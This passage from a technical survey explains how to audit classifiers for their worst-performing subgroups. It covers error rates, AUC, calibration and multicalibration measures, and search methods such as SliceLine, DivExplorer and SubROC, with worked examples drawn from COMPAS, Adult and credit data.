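The base rate does not appear in the definition of either rate, but it still affects both. In a subgroup of $n$ people, the classifier produces $n(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$ false positives and $np\,(1-\text{FNR})$ true positives. Precision, $v$, is the true positives divided by the sum of the two. Rearranging gives

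$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The first factor is 1 for a base rate of 50% and 0.43 for a base rate of 30%. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the classifier produces no false positives. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this relation to explain the dispute over COMPAS. Precision was about equal for black and white defendants at cut-offs of 4 or more, but their reoffending rates differed, so the two groups could not have had both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

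*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a numerical example in which each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. The base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and the threshold is a 50% risk for everyone.

| Group | Base rate | Precision | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 73.1% | 26.7% | 28.2% |
| B | 30% | 68.5% | 9.3% | 52.6% |

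Group A has the highest false positive rate and group B the highest false negative rate, although the score is equally trustworthy for both. Lowering B's threshold to 30% makes the error rates almost equal, but then people in B are labeled positive at a risk at which people in A would be labeled negative. A difference in error rates shows that one group bears more of a particular mistake, but not that the classifier has misestimated anyone's risk.

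A single error rate can also make a useless classifier look good. In one of the X-ray clusters, the classifier found 98% of the enlarged hearts, the best result of all 15, by labelling nearly every image positive. It correctly labelled only 2% of the normal hearts. Its accuracy in the cluster was 61%, no better than labelling every image positive. An auditor who uses error rates should check both the false negative rate and the false positive rate.

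### Ranking quality

Staff may also use a classifier's scores directly to rank people, for example for a limited number of treatment places. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures the quality of the ranking. (The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.) Pick one person at random from a subgroup's positives and one from its negatives. The AUC is the probability that the positive person has the higher score:

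$$\text{AUC}(G) = \Pr\big(s(X) > s(X') \mid X, X' \in G,\; Y = 1,\; Y' = 0\big),$$

where $s$ is the score, $Y$ and $Y'$ are the two people's true labels, and a tie counts as half. Suppose two ill people score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The ill person scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

If everyone in a subgroup has the same label, the AUC is undefined because there are no pairs of positive and negative cases to compare. This is a practical problem for small subgroups. A random sample of ten people from a population with a base rate of 10% has a 35% chance of containing no positives.

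*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) separates measures that can be calculated for one person, such as whether a label is right, from those that need a pair, such as AUC. The distinction matters when choosing which subgroups to audit, because a broad subgroup's accuracy cannot be lower than that of its worst part, but its AUC can be. Suppose an ill younger woman scores 0.4 and a healthy one 0.2, while an ill older woman scores 0.9 and a healthy one 0.6. The AUC is 1 within each age group but 0.75 for all four women, because the healthy older woman outranks the ill younger one. The worst subgroup by AUC may therefore be a broad one, even if every narrower subgroup is ranked perfectly.

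In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) trained a model on COMPAS records to give higher scores to defendants who were less likely to reoffend. The AUC was 0.737 among black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, so the model ranked white defendants less accurately within their own group. But black defendants who did not reoffend fared worse in comparisons across the two groups. They ranked as safer than white reoffenders in only 60% of pairs, while white defendants who did not reoffend ranked as safer than black reoffenders in 81%. These cross-group comparisons matter more if defendants of both races compete for the same places on a support programme. A difference in base rates can produce a gap in them, as it can in error rates.

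*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) lists another variant of AUC, which compares the scores of each group's positives with those of negatives from the whole population. Reports of a subgroup's AUC should therefore state which positives and negatives were compared.

AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold, so a classifier can rank a subgroup's cases well and still misclassify many of them. In another X-ray cluster, the AUC was 0.82, close to the overall 0.86, but the classifier missed 85% of the enlarged hearts. Most of the enlarged hearts scored higher than the normal hearts in the cluster but still fell below the threshold.

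### How class balance and size affect AUC

The precision-recall curve plots precision against the true positive rate, also called recall. The area under it, PR AUC, gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, so it suits cases where staff act only on the highest scores and false alarms are expensive. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two measures in a common form:

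$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{PR AUC} = 1 - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right].$$

Here the threshold $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen positive, $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over such choices, and $F(t)$ is the share of all people who score above $t$. With random scores, $\text{FPR}(t)$ equals $F(t)$, so PR AUC equals the base rate $p$. Random scores therefore give a PR AUC of 0.5 in a subgroup evenly split between positives and negatives and 0.1 in one with a base rate of 10%, while the ordinary AUC is 0.5 in both. As a result, PR AUC tends to be lowest in subgroups with few positives, whereas accuracy tends to be lowest in evenly split ones.

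The dependence on base rates also matters when a metric is used to improve a classifier. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly adjusted the scores to raise the PR AUC of both groups combined. The ranking improved mainly in the group with the higher base rate, and in the more realistic version of the test it got worse in the other group. Raising ordinary AUC instead improved the ranking in both groups. On real data, including Adult and COMPAS, the pattern was clear only where the groups' base rates differed a lot.

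Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, tested how the measures respond to class balance and subgroup size. They generated pairs of correlated random numbers, used a cut-off to turn one number in each pair into a true label, and used the other as the score. Because the correlation set the quality of the predictions, they could hold quality fixed while varying the subgroup's size or its share of negatives. PR AUC changed markedly with the share of negatives, while ordinary AUC changed only slightly. Neither rose or fell systematically with subgroup size, but both were noisier in small subgroups.

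They also tested average ranking loss, the mean number of negatives ranked above a positive. Apart from ties, this equals $(1 - \text{AUC})$ times the number of negatives, so it grows with subgroup size even when ranking quality stays the same. Like the size-weighted gap, it favours large subgroups.

The noise matters because a search picks out extreme values. Siegl and colleagues searched the Taiwan credit default data for the subgroups of at least 20 people with the lowest AUC. The five worst had 24 people on average, 96% of whom had not defaulted. Each therefore had about one defaulter, and its AUC depended almost entirely on where the classifier ranked that person. When the search used PR AUC instead, the five worst subgroups averaged 75 people, 99% of whom had not defaulted.

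To fix this, they multiply each subgroup's shortfall in AUC by its size and by a balance factor, the smaller of the two label counts divided by the larger. They also subtract the score of any broader subgroup that contains it, to avoid reporting the same problem repeatedly. With these changes, the five worst subgroups by AUC in the credit data averaged 1,506 people, 61% of them non-defaulters. The drawback is that a small or imbalanced subgroup needs a much larger shortfall to rank first.

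Siegl and colleagues also tested whether the search would find a planted fault. They reversed the ranking for 54 people in the Adult data, which cut that subgroup's AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. The adjusted search by AUC placed subgroups that closely matched the altered one at the top, while the unadjusted search missed it. Searches by PR AUC and average ranking loss did not find it even with the adjustments. Siegl and colleagues attribute this to the subgroup's small size and its mix of labels, which the adjustments only partly offset.

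## Calibration as the criterion

Accuracy and error rates depend only on which side of the threshold a score falls, and AUC depends only on the order of the scores. None of them checks whether the score is right as a probability. That matters when a doctor tells patients their risk of a heart attack, or when a lender sets interest rates by the predicted chance of default. Scores are calibrated within a subgroup $G$ if, among its members with a score of $v$, a share $v$ have a positive label:

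$$\Pr\big(Y = 1 \mid s(X) = v,\; X \in G\big) = v \quad \text{for every score } v.$$

Suppose a classifier for an illness gives everyone in subgroup A a score of 0.45 and everyone in subgroup B a score of 0.10. The threshold is 0.5, so it labels all of them negative.

| Subgroup | Score | Base rate | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 45% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 30% | 70% | 0.20 |

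Subgroup A has the lowest accuracy, but B has the largest calibration error. A's accuracy is low because its base rate is close to 50%, while B's scores understate its members' risk by a factor of three. Raising B's scores to 0.30 would remove the calibration error without changing any decision, so B's accuracy would stay at 70%. But a clinic that called in everyone whose original score was above 0.25 would see all of A and none of B.

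Real classifiers give many different scores, and usually too few people share any one score to compare it with a frequency. Auditors therefore group similar scores into bins. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on medical prediction tasks, uses the common version with ten bins of equal width. For a single subgroup of $n$ people, the formula is

$$\text{CE}(G) = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b\big|,$$

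where $n_b$ is the number of members in bin $b$, $\bar{s}_b$ is their mean score and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of them with a positive label.

### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

Good calibration on a subgroup does not guarantee good calibration on its parts. Suppose half of subgroup A has a base rate of 80% and the other half 10%. A score of 0.45 for everyone is calibrated on A as a whole, but the calibration error is 0.35 in each half. The classifier also misses every ill person in the half where most people are ill.

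Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, had a similar worry about loans. If few people in a community repay, a lender gains little from telling them apart, and a classifier built for profit may give them all the same low score, including those who would repay. The researchers therefore proposed multicalibration, which requires a small calibration error on every subgroup in a family.

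Their binned version has two settings, a tolerance $\alpha$ and a bin width $\lambda$. Within each subgroup, the mean score in every bin that holds at least a share $\alpha\lambda$ of the subgroup must lie within $\alpha$ of the bin's mean true probability. With both set to 0.1, there are ten bins, and the rule ignores any that hold less than 1% of a subgroup, so it ignores less than 10% of the subgroup in total. An auditor can't observe true probabilities and has to use the share of positive labels instead, which is a good substitute only if the bin has enough people.

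A subgroup's accuracy is the weighted average of its parts' accuracies, but its calibration error can be smaller than the weighted average of its parts' errors. Predictions that are too high in one part can cancel predictions that are too low in another, so a subgroup can have zero calibration error even when every part has a large one. If the bins stay the same, the subgroup's error is never larger than the weighted average.

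Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, studied a weaker requirement, which limits only the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(X)\,(s(X) - Y)\big] \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in a chosen class.}$$

In the simplest case, $c(X)$ is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else. A second version uses −1 instead of 1 to detect scores that are too low. The average is over the whole population, so small subgroups count for less, as they do in the size-weighted gap.

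Multiaccuracy can also fail to detect useless scores. Suppose 50 of 100 people are ill, and a classifier gives a random half of the 100 a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. The mean score and the base rate are both 0.5, so the average error is zero. But about half the people with each score are ill, so the calibration error is about 0.4. Multiaccuracy has the advantage of needing fewer records, because it requires only one average per subgroup.

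To audit for multiaccuracy, Kim and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's errors from people's features. In one test, they corrected a model that labels faces as male or female, using 855 of the portraits from *Gender Shades*. On the other 415 portraits, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%, although the auditing model had no information about skin colour beyond the images. The rate for darker-skinned men rose from 1.0% to 2.9%, an increase from about one man to three. The method also audits people with scores above 0.5 separately from those with scores below it, so it partially checks calibration, using two bins.

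### Finding the worst-calibrated subgroup

A calibration audit starts by setting the score bins. For each subgroup and bin, the auditor subtracts the share of positive labels from the mean score. The difference, called the residual, is positive where scores are too high. The invented example below has two age groups and two bins.

| Age | Score bin | People | Mean score | Share positive | Residual | Residual × people | Residual ÷ standard error |
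|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | Below 0.5 | 800 | 0.20 | 25% | −0.05 | −40 | −3.5 |
| Under 60 | 0.5 or more | 200 | 0.70 | 65% | +0.05 | +10 | +1.5 |
| 60 and over | Below 0.5 | 80 | 0.20 | 30% | −0.10 | −8 | −2.2 |
| 60 and over | 0.5 or more | 20 | 0.70 | 50% | +0.20 | +4 | +2.0 |

The standard error, $\sqrt{\bar{s}_b(1-\bar{s}_b)/n_b}$, is the typical size of the residual that chance would produce if the scores were right.

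The auditor then picks the bin with the largest residual, ignoring the sign, but the result depends on how the audit accounts for bin size. The largest raw residual, 0.20, belongs to older people with high scores, but there are only 20 of them. A minimum of 50 people per bin would exclude them, and older people with low scores would have the largest residual. If the auditor instead multiplies each residual by the number of people in the bin, or divides it by its standard error, the worst bin is younger people with low scores, who have 40 more positive cases than the scores predict. If the auditor wants one figure per subgroup, the binned formula gives a calibration error of 0.05 for the under-60s and 0.12 for the older group.

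With a single bin, the same data would give 0.03 and 0.04, because the scores that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. Splitting bins further never lowers the measured error, but some of the rise is noise. If a subgroup of 200 people has perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, chance alone would give it a measured error of about 0.03 with two bins and 0.07 with ten, since each of the ten bins has only 20 people. A subgroup of 20,000 would get about 0.007 with ten bins. An accuracy estimate from 200 people is noisy too, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. The calibration formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations in either direction add to the error, and small subgroups look worse than they are.

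Measured calibration error depends on where the bins are placed as well as how many there are. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, compared ten bins of equal width with ten bins of equal numbers of people, across 1,248 combinations of group and model. The average calibration error was 0.069 with equal widths and 0.076 with equal numbers, and the two methods ranked the combinations in nearly the same order. In the most extreme case, though, the two methods' results differed by 0.069, as much as the average error with equal widths. The error in the worst bin averaged 0.341, about five times the average over all bins. *KAISEN* treats this as evidence of serious miscalibration in part of the score range, but the worst of ten bins may contain very few people, so some of the error is probably due to chance.

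Bins with equal numbers of people have a further problem when many people share the same score. A boundary can fall among them, and who goes into which bin then depends on the order of the records. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of programs that detect faked images of people, reported significant calibration gaps between demographic groups in a preliminary version. After a correction for tied scores, every subgroup's measured error fell by a factor of two to four, and no gap was distinguishable from zero. The data covered only 70 people, too few to rule out smaller gaps.

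### Measuring calibration without bins

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, do without bins. They sort a subgroup's members by score and look for the range of scores in which the number of positives differs most from the number the scores predict. They divide that difference by the size of the subgroup, and then by the amount of noise to expect:

$$D_G = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\text{score ranges}}\Big|\sum_{i}(y_i - s_i)\Big|, \qquad \sigma_G = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i} s_i(1-s_i)}.$$

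The sum for $D_G$ runs over members in the range, and the sum for $\sigma_G$ over all members. The worst subgroup is the one with the largest $D_G/\sigma_G$. In the example with two age groups, if everyone has the mean score of their bin, $D_G$ is 0.04 for the under-60s and 0.08 for the older group. Dividing by $\sigma_G$ gives 3.1 and 1.9, which reverses the order. Perfectly calibrated scores would give about 1.6 on average in a large subgroup, so the older group's result could easily be due to chance.

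Guy and colleagues tried the measure on a model that predicts whether a California household has a tablet computer. They kept a quarter of the 134,094 households for testing and generated 1,000 subgroups of at least ten households each. They then recalibrated the model by isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts scores to match observed frequencies without reversing their order. They multiply the measure by the whole population's $\sigma$ to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, and this scaled measure fell from 0.057 to 0.017. Without the scaling, the worst subgroup's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.53, even though recalibration had improved the scores overall. The expected figure from chance alone is about 0.2 in the subgroups concerned, and higher in the worst of 1,000.

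A drawback of the scaling, which Guy and colleagues acknowledge, is that their measure is sensitive to small subgroups only once larger ones are fairly well calibrated. Before recalibration, the maximum of 0.057 came from the whole population, which the measure counts as a group, so the audit did not single out any subgroup. An auditor worried about a particular minority should therefore look at that group's figure as well as the maximum.

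*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) separates overall error from differences in error between groups, which a single maximum combines. For each region of the data, it estimates the average error for everyone and the difference in error between a focal group and a reference group. If a model overstates everyone's risk equally, the first figure is large and the second is zero. The audit limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% across the quantities it tests together. Because both figures are averages, opposite errors within a region can still cancel, as they can in multiaccuracy.

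### The conflict with equal error rates

The dispute over COMPAS showed that equal precision and equal error rates generally conflict when base rates differ. Calibration conflicts with equal error rates in a similar way, even without a threshold. If scores are calibrated, their mean in a subgroup equals its base rate $p$. If $s_1$ is the mean score of the subgroup's positives and $s_0$ that of its negatives, then $p = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0$, which rearranges to $p/(1-p) = s_0/(1-s_1)$ unless the scores are perfect. Two subgroups with the same $s_1$ and $s_0$ must therefore have the same base rate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain in one city on each of ten days, and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are calibrated. But with a threshold of 50%, the false positive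 rate is 100% in the first city and zero in the second. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept, though, that there can be reason to equalise error rates where past discrimination has shaped the base rates.

### Experiments on tabular data

Classifiers may not need special treatment to be well calibrated on subgroups. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* on five tabular datasets, covering income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical visits. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups per dataset, each with more than 0.5% of the records, and trained over 1,000 models of six types. They then made more than 40,000 runs of algorithms that correct scores for multicalibration, varying the settings and the share of training data held back for the correction.

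The table shows the worst subgroup's calibration error on MEPS, the medical dataset, averaged over five data splits. The measure smooths across nearby scores instead of binning them. "HKRR" is the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and "HJZ" is a later family of algorithms by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao.

| Model | No correction | HKRR | HJZ | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
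| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Neither algorithm made a statistically significant improvement to the first three models, which were already well calibrated overall. The other three benefited, and for naive Bayes, isotonic regression achieved most of the gain without using subgroup information. The main exception was mortgages, where the algorithms reduced the worst error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for the first three models. This lowered the neural network's accuracy by about 2%.

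HKRR's result is the same in every row, presumably because the best setting used all the training data for the correction and left none for the model. Its accuracy was 83.5% throughout. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives the base rate in this dataset as 16.9%, so always predicting the more common outcome would be right 83.1% of the time. A classifier can therefore have a low worst-case calibration error while being barely more accurate than a constant answer.

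The choice of measure also affected which correction looked useful. For the decision tree, HJZ reduced the worst subgroup's error from 0.261 to 0.156 when measured with ten bins, but only from 0.166 to 0.155 when measured with smoothing, a drop within the variation between splits. Hansen and colleagues found that the two measures converged as subgroups grew.

Tax and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, reached a more favourable view of multicalibration. Their method, MCGrad, trains a model on people's features and existing scores, uses it to correct the scores, and repeats this until results on held-out data stop improving. The user names the attributes to protect but does not have to list subgroups. On 11 datasets, with logistic regression as the starting model and a large family of automatically generated subgroups, MCGrad reduced the worst value of $D_G/\sigma_G$ by 56% on average, compared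 with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for HKRR.

Tax and colleagues say this contradicts the finding that isotonic regression is often competitive, but the two studies are easier to reconcile than they suggest. Dividing by $\sigma_G$ makes the same miscalibration count for more in a larger dataset, and several of their datasets have over a million records. The reduction was 93% on an employment dataset with 3.2 million records, but only 4% on the Taiwan credit data and 3% on MEPS, which has 11,079 records in this version and where the starting model showed little evidence of miscalibration. At the dataset sizes most worst-subgroup audits use, then, both studies found little to gain from correcting an already well-calibrated model.

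Meta has also used MCGrad on hundreds of its own models. In live tests, it significantly outperformed an older calibration method on 24 of 27 models. On another platform, it reduced overall calibration error for 86% of 120 models. These tests measured performance across all users, so they are evidence that the correction is practical at scale, but not that it helped the worst-calibrated subgroup.

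## Checking subgroups one by one and skipping those that cannot be worst

Once an auditor has chosen a family of subgroups and a criterion, the surest way to find the worst subgroup is exhaustive search, which computes the criterion for every subgroup in the family. When the subgroups are conjunctions of conditions, the search usually starts with single conditions such as "women" or "over 60", then moves to pairs such as "women over 60", then triples, and so on.

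Programs such as *AutoSlicer* (2022) let the user set a maximum number of conditions and a minimum number of people for each subgroup. The maximum shortens the list of subgroups to check. In Adult, race, sex, age decade, education and marital status produce 24,479 conjunctions, but only 4,153 have three conditions or fewer. The minimum also saves work, because adding a condition can never add people to a subgroup. If the minimum is 100 and there are fewer than 100 black women in their eighties, the search can skip every narrower subgroup of them. The naive method that *HiBug2* (2025) uses as a baseline instead lists every possible subgroup and then looks for matching records.

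In the pseudocode below, `s` is the size floor, `L` is the depth limit, and the criterion is the error rate (one minus accuracy).

```
record = 0
level = all single conditions that at least s people meet
for depth = 1 to L:
    for each subgroup G in level:
        if errors(G) / people(G) > record:
            record = errors(G) / people(G)
            worst = G
    next = empty list
    for each subgroup G in level:
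        for each condition c on an attribute listed after those in G:
            H = members of G who meet c
            if people(H) >= s: add H to next
    level = next
return worst, record
```

The attributes have a fixed order, so the search builds "women over 60" only once, by adding age to sex.

### Why a good result does not rule out a bad one inside it

Looking only inside subgroups with poor accuracy saves time but can miss the worst subgroup, because a subgroup with high accuracy can contain a smaller one with low accuracy. For example, a subgroup of 1,000 people with 95% accuracy contains 50 errors. All 50 could fall on the same 100 people, whose accuracy would then be 50%, while another 100 members might have no errors.

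In their COMPAS example in *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis count only a "high risk" rating as a prediction of reoffending. Their threshold is stricter than ProPublica's cut-off of 5, so their false positive rates are lower.

| Defendants | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| All | 8.8% |
| Black men | 15.0% |
| Black men with no prior offences | 9.7% |
| Black men with more than three prior offences | 26.7% |
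| Black men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences | 30.8% |

Adding a condition to "black men" can bring the rate almost back to the average or nearly double it.

A subgroup can also perform badly when none of its conditions does so alone. Pastor and colleagues generated 50,000 records with ten random yes-or-no attributes and trained a classifier to label a record positive when three of the attributes, $a$, $b$ and $c$, had the same value. They then reversed the true labels of half the records in which the three matched. If the classifier had learned its rule exactly, the false positive rate would be 14% overall, 14% for records with $a = 1$, 33% for those with $a = b = 1$, and 100% for those with $a = b = c = 1$. A search that only looked within single conditions with high false positive rates would therefore skip $a = 1$.

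### A limit on the error rate

The number of errors behaves more predictably than the error rate. Narrowing a subgroup takes people out, which can remove errors but never add any. So if $G$ contains $e$ errors, any subgroup $H$ inside it contains at most $e$. With a size floor, $H$ also has at least $s$ people, and therefore

$$\text{error rate}(H) = \frac{\text{errors}(H)}{|H|} \le \frac{e}{s}.$$

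The search can skip subgroups by using a pruning bound, which is the highest error rate any narrower subgroup could have. Suppose the floor is 100 people and a subgroup contains 30 errors. At worst, all 30 fall in a narrower subgroup of exactly 100 people, for an error rate of 30%. If the search has already found a subgroup with an error rate of 35%, it can skip all the narrower subgroups without counting anyone in them. In the pseudocode, one extra line before the search extends `G` skips `G` if `errors(G) / s <= record`. This saves time but cannot change the highest error rate found, because no skipped subgroup could have exceeded the record.

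The invented subgroups below show how the bound differs from the error rate itself. The floor is 100 and the record is 35%.

| Subgroup | People | Errors | Error rate | Highest possible rate inside | Search inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 60 | 400 | 30 | 7.5% | 30% | No |
| Men over 60 | 120 | 36 | 30% | 36% | Yes |
| Men under 25 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% | Yes |

Men under 25 have a much lower error rate than men over 60, yet the search has to examine them more closely, because their 100 errors are enough to fill a subgroup of the minimum size. For a subgroup with an error rate of 10%, the bound drops below 35% only if the subgroup has fewer than 350 people. The bound therefore rules out little among the broad subgroups at the start of the search and more among the smaller ones that come later. It is useful only if there is a minimum size. Without one, $s$ is 1, and a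 single error is enough to raise the bound to 100%.

The bound rules out more subgroups when a high record is set early, so some programs examine the most promising subgroups first. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) tightens the bound by using every broader subgroup that contains the one being checked. For example, black women over 60 fall within the subgroups of black women, black people over 60 and women over 60. If those three subgroups contain 80, 25 and 90 errors, there are at most 25 errors among black women over 60.

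The same reasoning works for the false positive rate, but only if the floor applies to the number of people whose true label is negative. A subgroup of 100 people might include only one such person, and if the classifier got that person wrong, the rate would be 100%. Calibration error needs a different bound, because opposite errors that cancel in a subgroup can reappear when the subgroup is split.

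### Slice Finder, SliceLine and DivExplorer

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, which searches subgroups level by level. For each subgroup, it compares the classifier's average loss, a penalty for wrong or overconfident probabilities, with the average for everyone else. It reports the subgroup if the difference is statistically significant and large relative to the spread of individual losses. It does not search within subgroups it has reported, and it stops after a chosen number of reports. On the Adult dataset, it reported married people, who were 14,065 of about 30,000 records, so any worse subgroup defined by marriage plus another condition could not appear in the results. This suits the method's aim of giving developers a few large, simple problems to fix, but not an audit for the worst subgroup.

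SliceLine replaced that rule with an exact search for the highest-scoring subgroups, made fast by doing the counting with matrix multiplication. One matrix has a row for each person and a column for each condition, with a 1 wherever the person meets the condition. A second matrix marks each candidate subgroup's conditions in the same way. Multiplying the two gives the number of each subgroup's conditions that each person meets, and a person who meets all of them is a member. On Adult, Sagadeeva and Boehm's main version took 5.6 seconds for up to three conditions and at most 68 seconds with no limit. On larger datasets with many correlated attributes, they had to stop at three or four conditions. The score rises with a subgroup's error rate but includes a penalty for small size. At the weighting they used in most experiments, a subgroup with 1% of the records needs more than six times the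 overall error rate to score above zero. If the classifier is wrong about more than 16% of people overall, no subgroup of that size can score above zero, even if the classifier is wrong about everyone in it. SliceLine is now a built-in function of SystemDS, Apache's open-source machine learning system. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes its use on image models.

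DivExplorer, a tool built by Pastor and colleagues, also in 2021, uses frequent-pattern mining, which finds combinations of items that often occur together, such as products in shopping baskets. DivExplorer treats each person as a basket containing items such as "male" and "no prior offences". As it counts the people with each combination, it also counts the outcomes needed to calculate the error rate. For the false-positive rate, these are false positives, true negatives, and people with a positive true label, who don't affect the rate. It reports every subgroup that meets the size floor, so it needs no pruning bound for the criterion. Pastor and colleagues searched datasets with up to 21 attributes this way, typically in seconds. The full list also shows which conditions bring a rate back towards the average, as having no prior offences does for black men in COMPAS. To shorten the list,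 the auditor can drop any subgroup whose result barely changes when one of its conditions is removed.

### SubROC

Counting errors does not help with AUC, which depends on how pairs of people rank against each other. Siegl and colleagues worked out pruning bounds for AUC, PR AUC and average ranking loss, and built them into SubROC. For AUC, its score for a subgroup is

$$\text{score}(G) = |G|^{a} \cdot B(G)^{b} \cdot \big(\text{AUC}(\text{all}) - \text{AUC}(G)\big),$$

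where $B(G)$ is the balance factor, which is 1 for evenly split labels and close to 0 for very uneven ones. The auditor chooses the weights $a$ and $b$. With both at 0, only the shortfall in AUC matters. Higher weights favour large subgroups with evenly split labels.

SubROC then subtracts the highest score of any broader subgroup that contains $G$, so the result is positive only if $G$ scores higher than every such subgroup. Without this penalty, the top five subgroups in a search of Adult by average ranking loss were married people and four subsets of them, such as married people born in the United States and married white people.

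The bound for AUC comes from the lowest AUC that any part of the subgroup could have. This is 0 if even one positive person scores below a negative person, because those two people alone have an AUC of 0. It is 0.5 if no pair is in the wrong order but some positives tie with negatives, and 1 if every positive scores above every negative. Nearly every real subgroup has at least one pair in the wrong order, so with both weights at 0 the bound almost always equals the overall AUC.

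For PR AUC, the worst case is the lowest-scoring positive person and all the negatives. For average ranking loss, the only positive in the worst case is the person with the most negatives ranked above them, because removing the other positives raises the average to that person's count of higher-ranked negatives.

The size and balance terms also need a bound. If $a$ is no larger than $b$, their product is greatest for a subset that keeps everyone with the rarer label and an equal number of the others. With $P$ positives and $N$ negatives, it can't exceed $(2\min(P, N))^{a}$. Suppose the overall AUC is 0.83 and a subgroup of 500 people includes 20 with the rarer label. With both weights at 1, nothing inside it can score more than $2 \times 20 \times 0.83 = 33.2$. If the auditor wants the five worst subgroups and has already found five that score higher than this, the search can skip everything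 inside this subgroup. Unlike the bound for AUC alone, this one differs from subgroup to subgroup, so the auditor can use it to decide where to search.

Siegl and colleagues timed searches for subgroups defined by up to four conditions and containing at least 20 people, using the scores of a naive Bayes classifier. Each search used a quarter of the dataset. Census is a US income dataset of 199,523 people. The table gives median search times for AUC without and with pruning.

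| Dataset | Both weights 0 | Both weights 0.1 | Both weights 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 20.5 hours → 12 minutes | 20.2 → 20.3 hours | 20.8 → 3.2 hours |
| Taiwan credit default | 82 → 1 minute | 83 → 88 minutes | 83 → 21 minutes |
| Adult | 16 → 18 minutes | 16 → 19 minutes | 16 → 2 minutes |
| German credit | 15 → 18 seconds | 15 → 25 seconds | 15 → 23 seconds |

The largest gain, a factor of 101, came on Census with both weights at 0, where the search evaluated only 1% of the subgroups. Presumably it soon found enough subgroups with an AUC of 0, after which no other subgroup could score lower. On Adult with the same weights, it evaluated 96% of the subgroups, and computing the bounds took more time than skipping the other 4% saved. On German credit, pruning slowed the search at every weight. A slowdown of ten seconds hardly matters, but an auditor with a small dataset has no reason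 to use the bounds.

The 12-minute search is also the least useful. In a separate test on Census with a stronger classifier, the five worst subgroups by unweighted AUC averaged 25 people, and only one passed a significance test. With the full method and both weights at 1, the five worst averaged 6,753 people. For an auditor who wants results like these, the relevant speedup is from 20.8 hours to 3.2 hours.

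Pruning worked better for average ranking loss than for PR AUC. For average ranking loss, it cut a search of the Taiwan credit data from 75 minutes to 8 seconds with both weights at 0. The best result for PR AUC was on the same data with both weights at 1, where pruning cut the search from 79 minutes to three and a half.

### The planted subgroup

Which subgroup the search returns depends on the weights, as a planted fault in Adult shows. Siegl and colleagues reversed the scores of 54 people, a subgroup they picked at random from those with up to three conditions and 0.4% to 0.6% of the searched records. Using AUC, the full method found this subgroup under each of the three weightings they tried, but the unweighted search did not.

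The formula explains both results. The table shows its values, before the penalty for redundancy, for the planted subgroup and two others reported in the searches of Adult. The overall AUC is 0.83.

| Subgroup | People | AUC | Balance factor | Score, weights 0 | Score, weights 0.1 | Score, weights 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 to 33, vocational degree, not in a family | 20 | 0.00 | 0.05 | **0.83** | 0.83 | 0.9 |
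| Planted subgroup | 54 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.73 | **0.95** | 10 |
| Married people | 5,280 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.18 | **334** |

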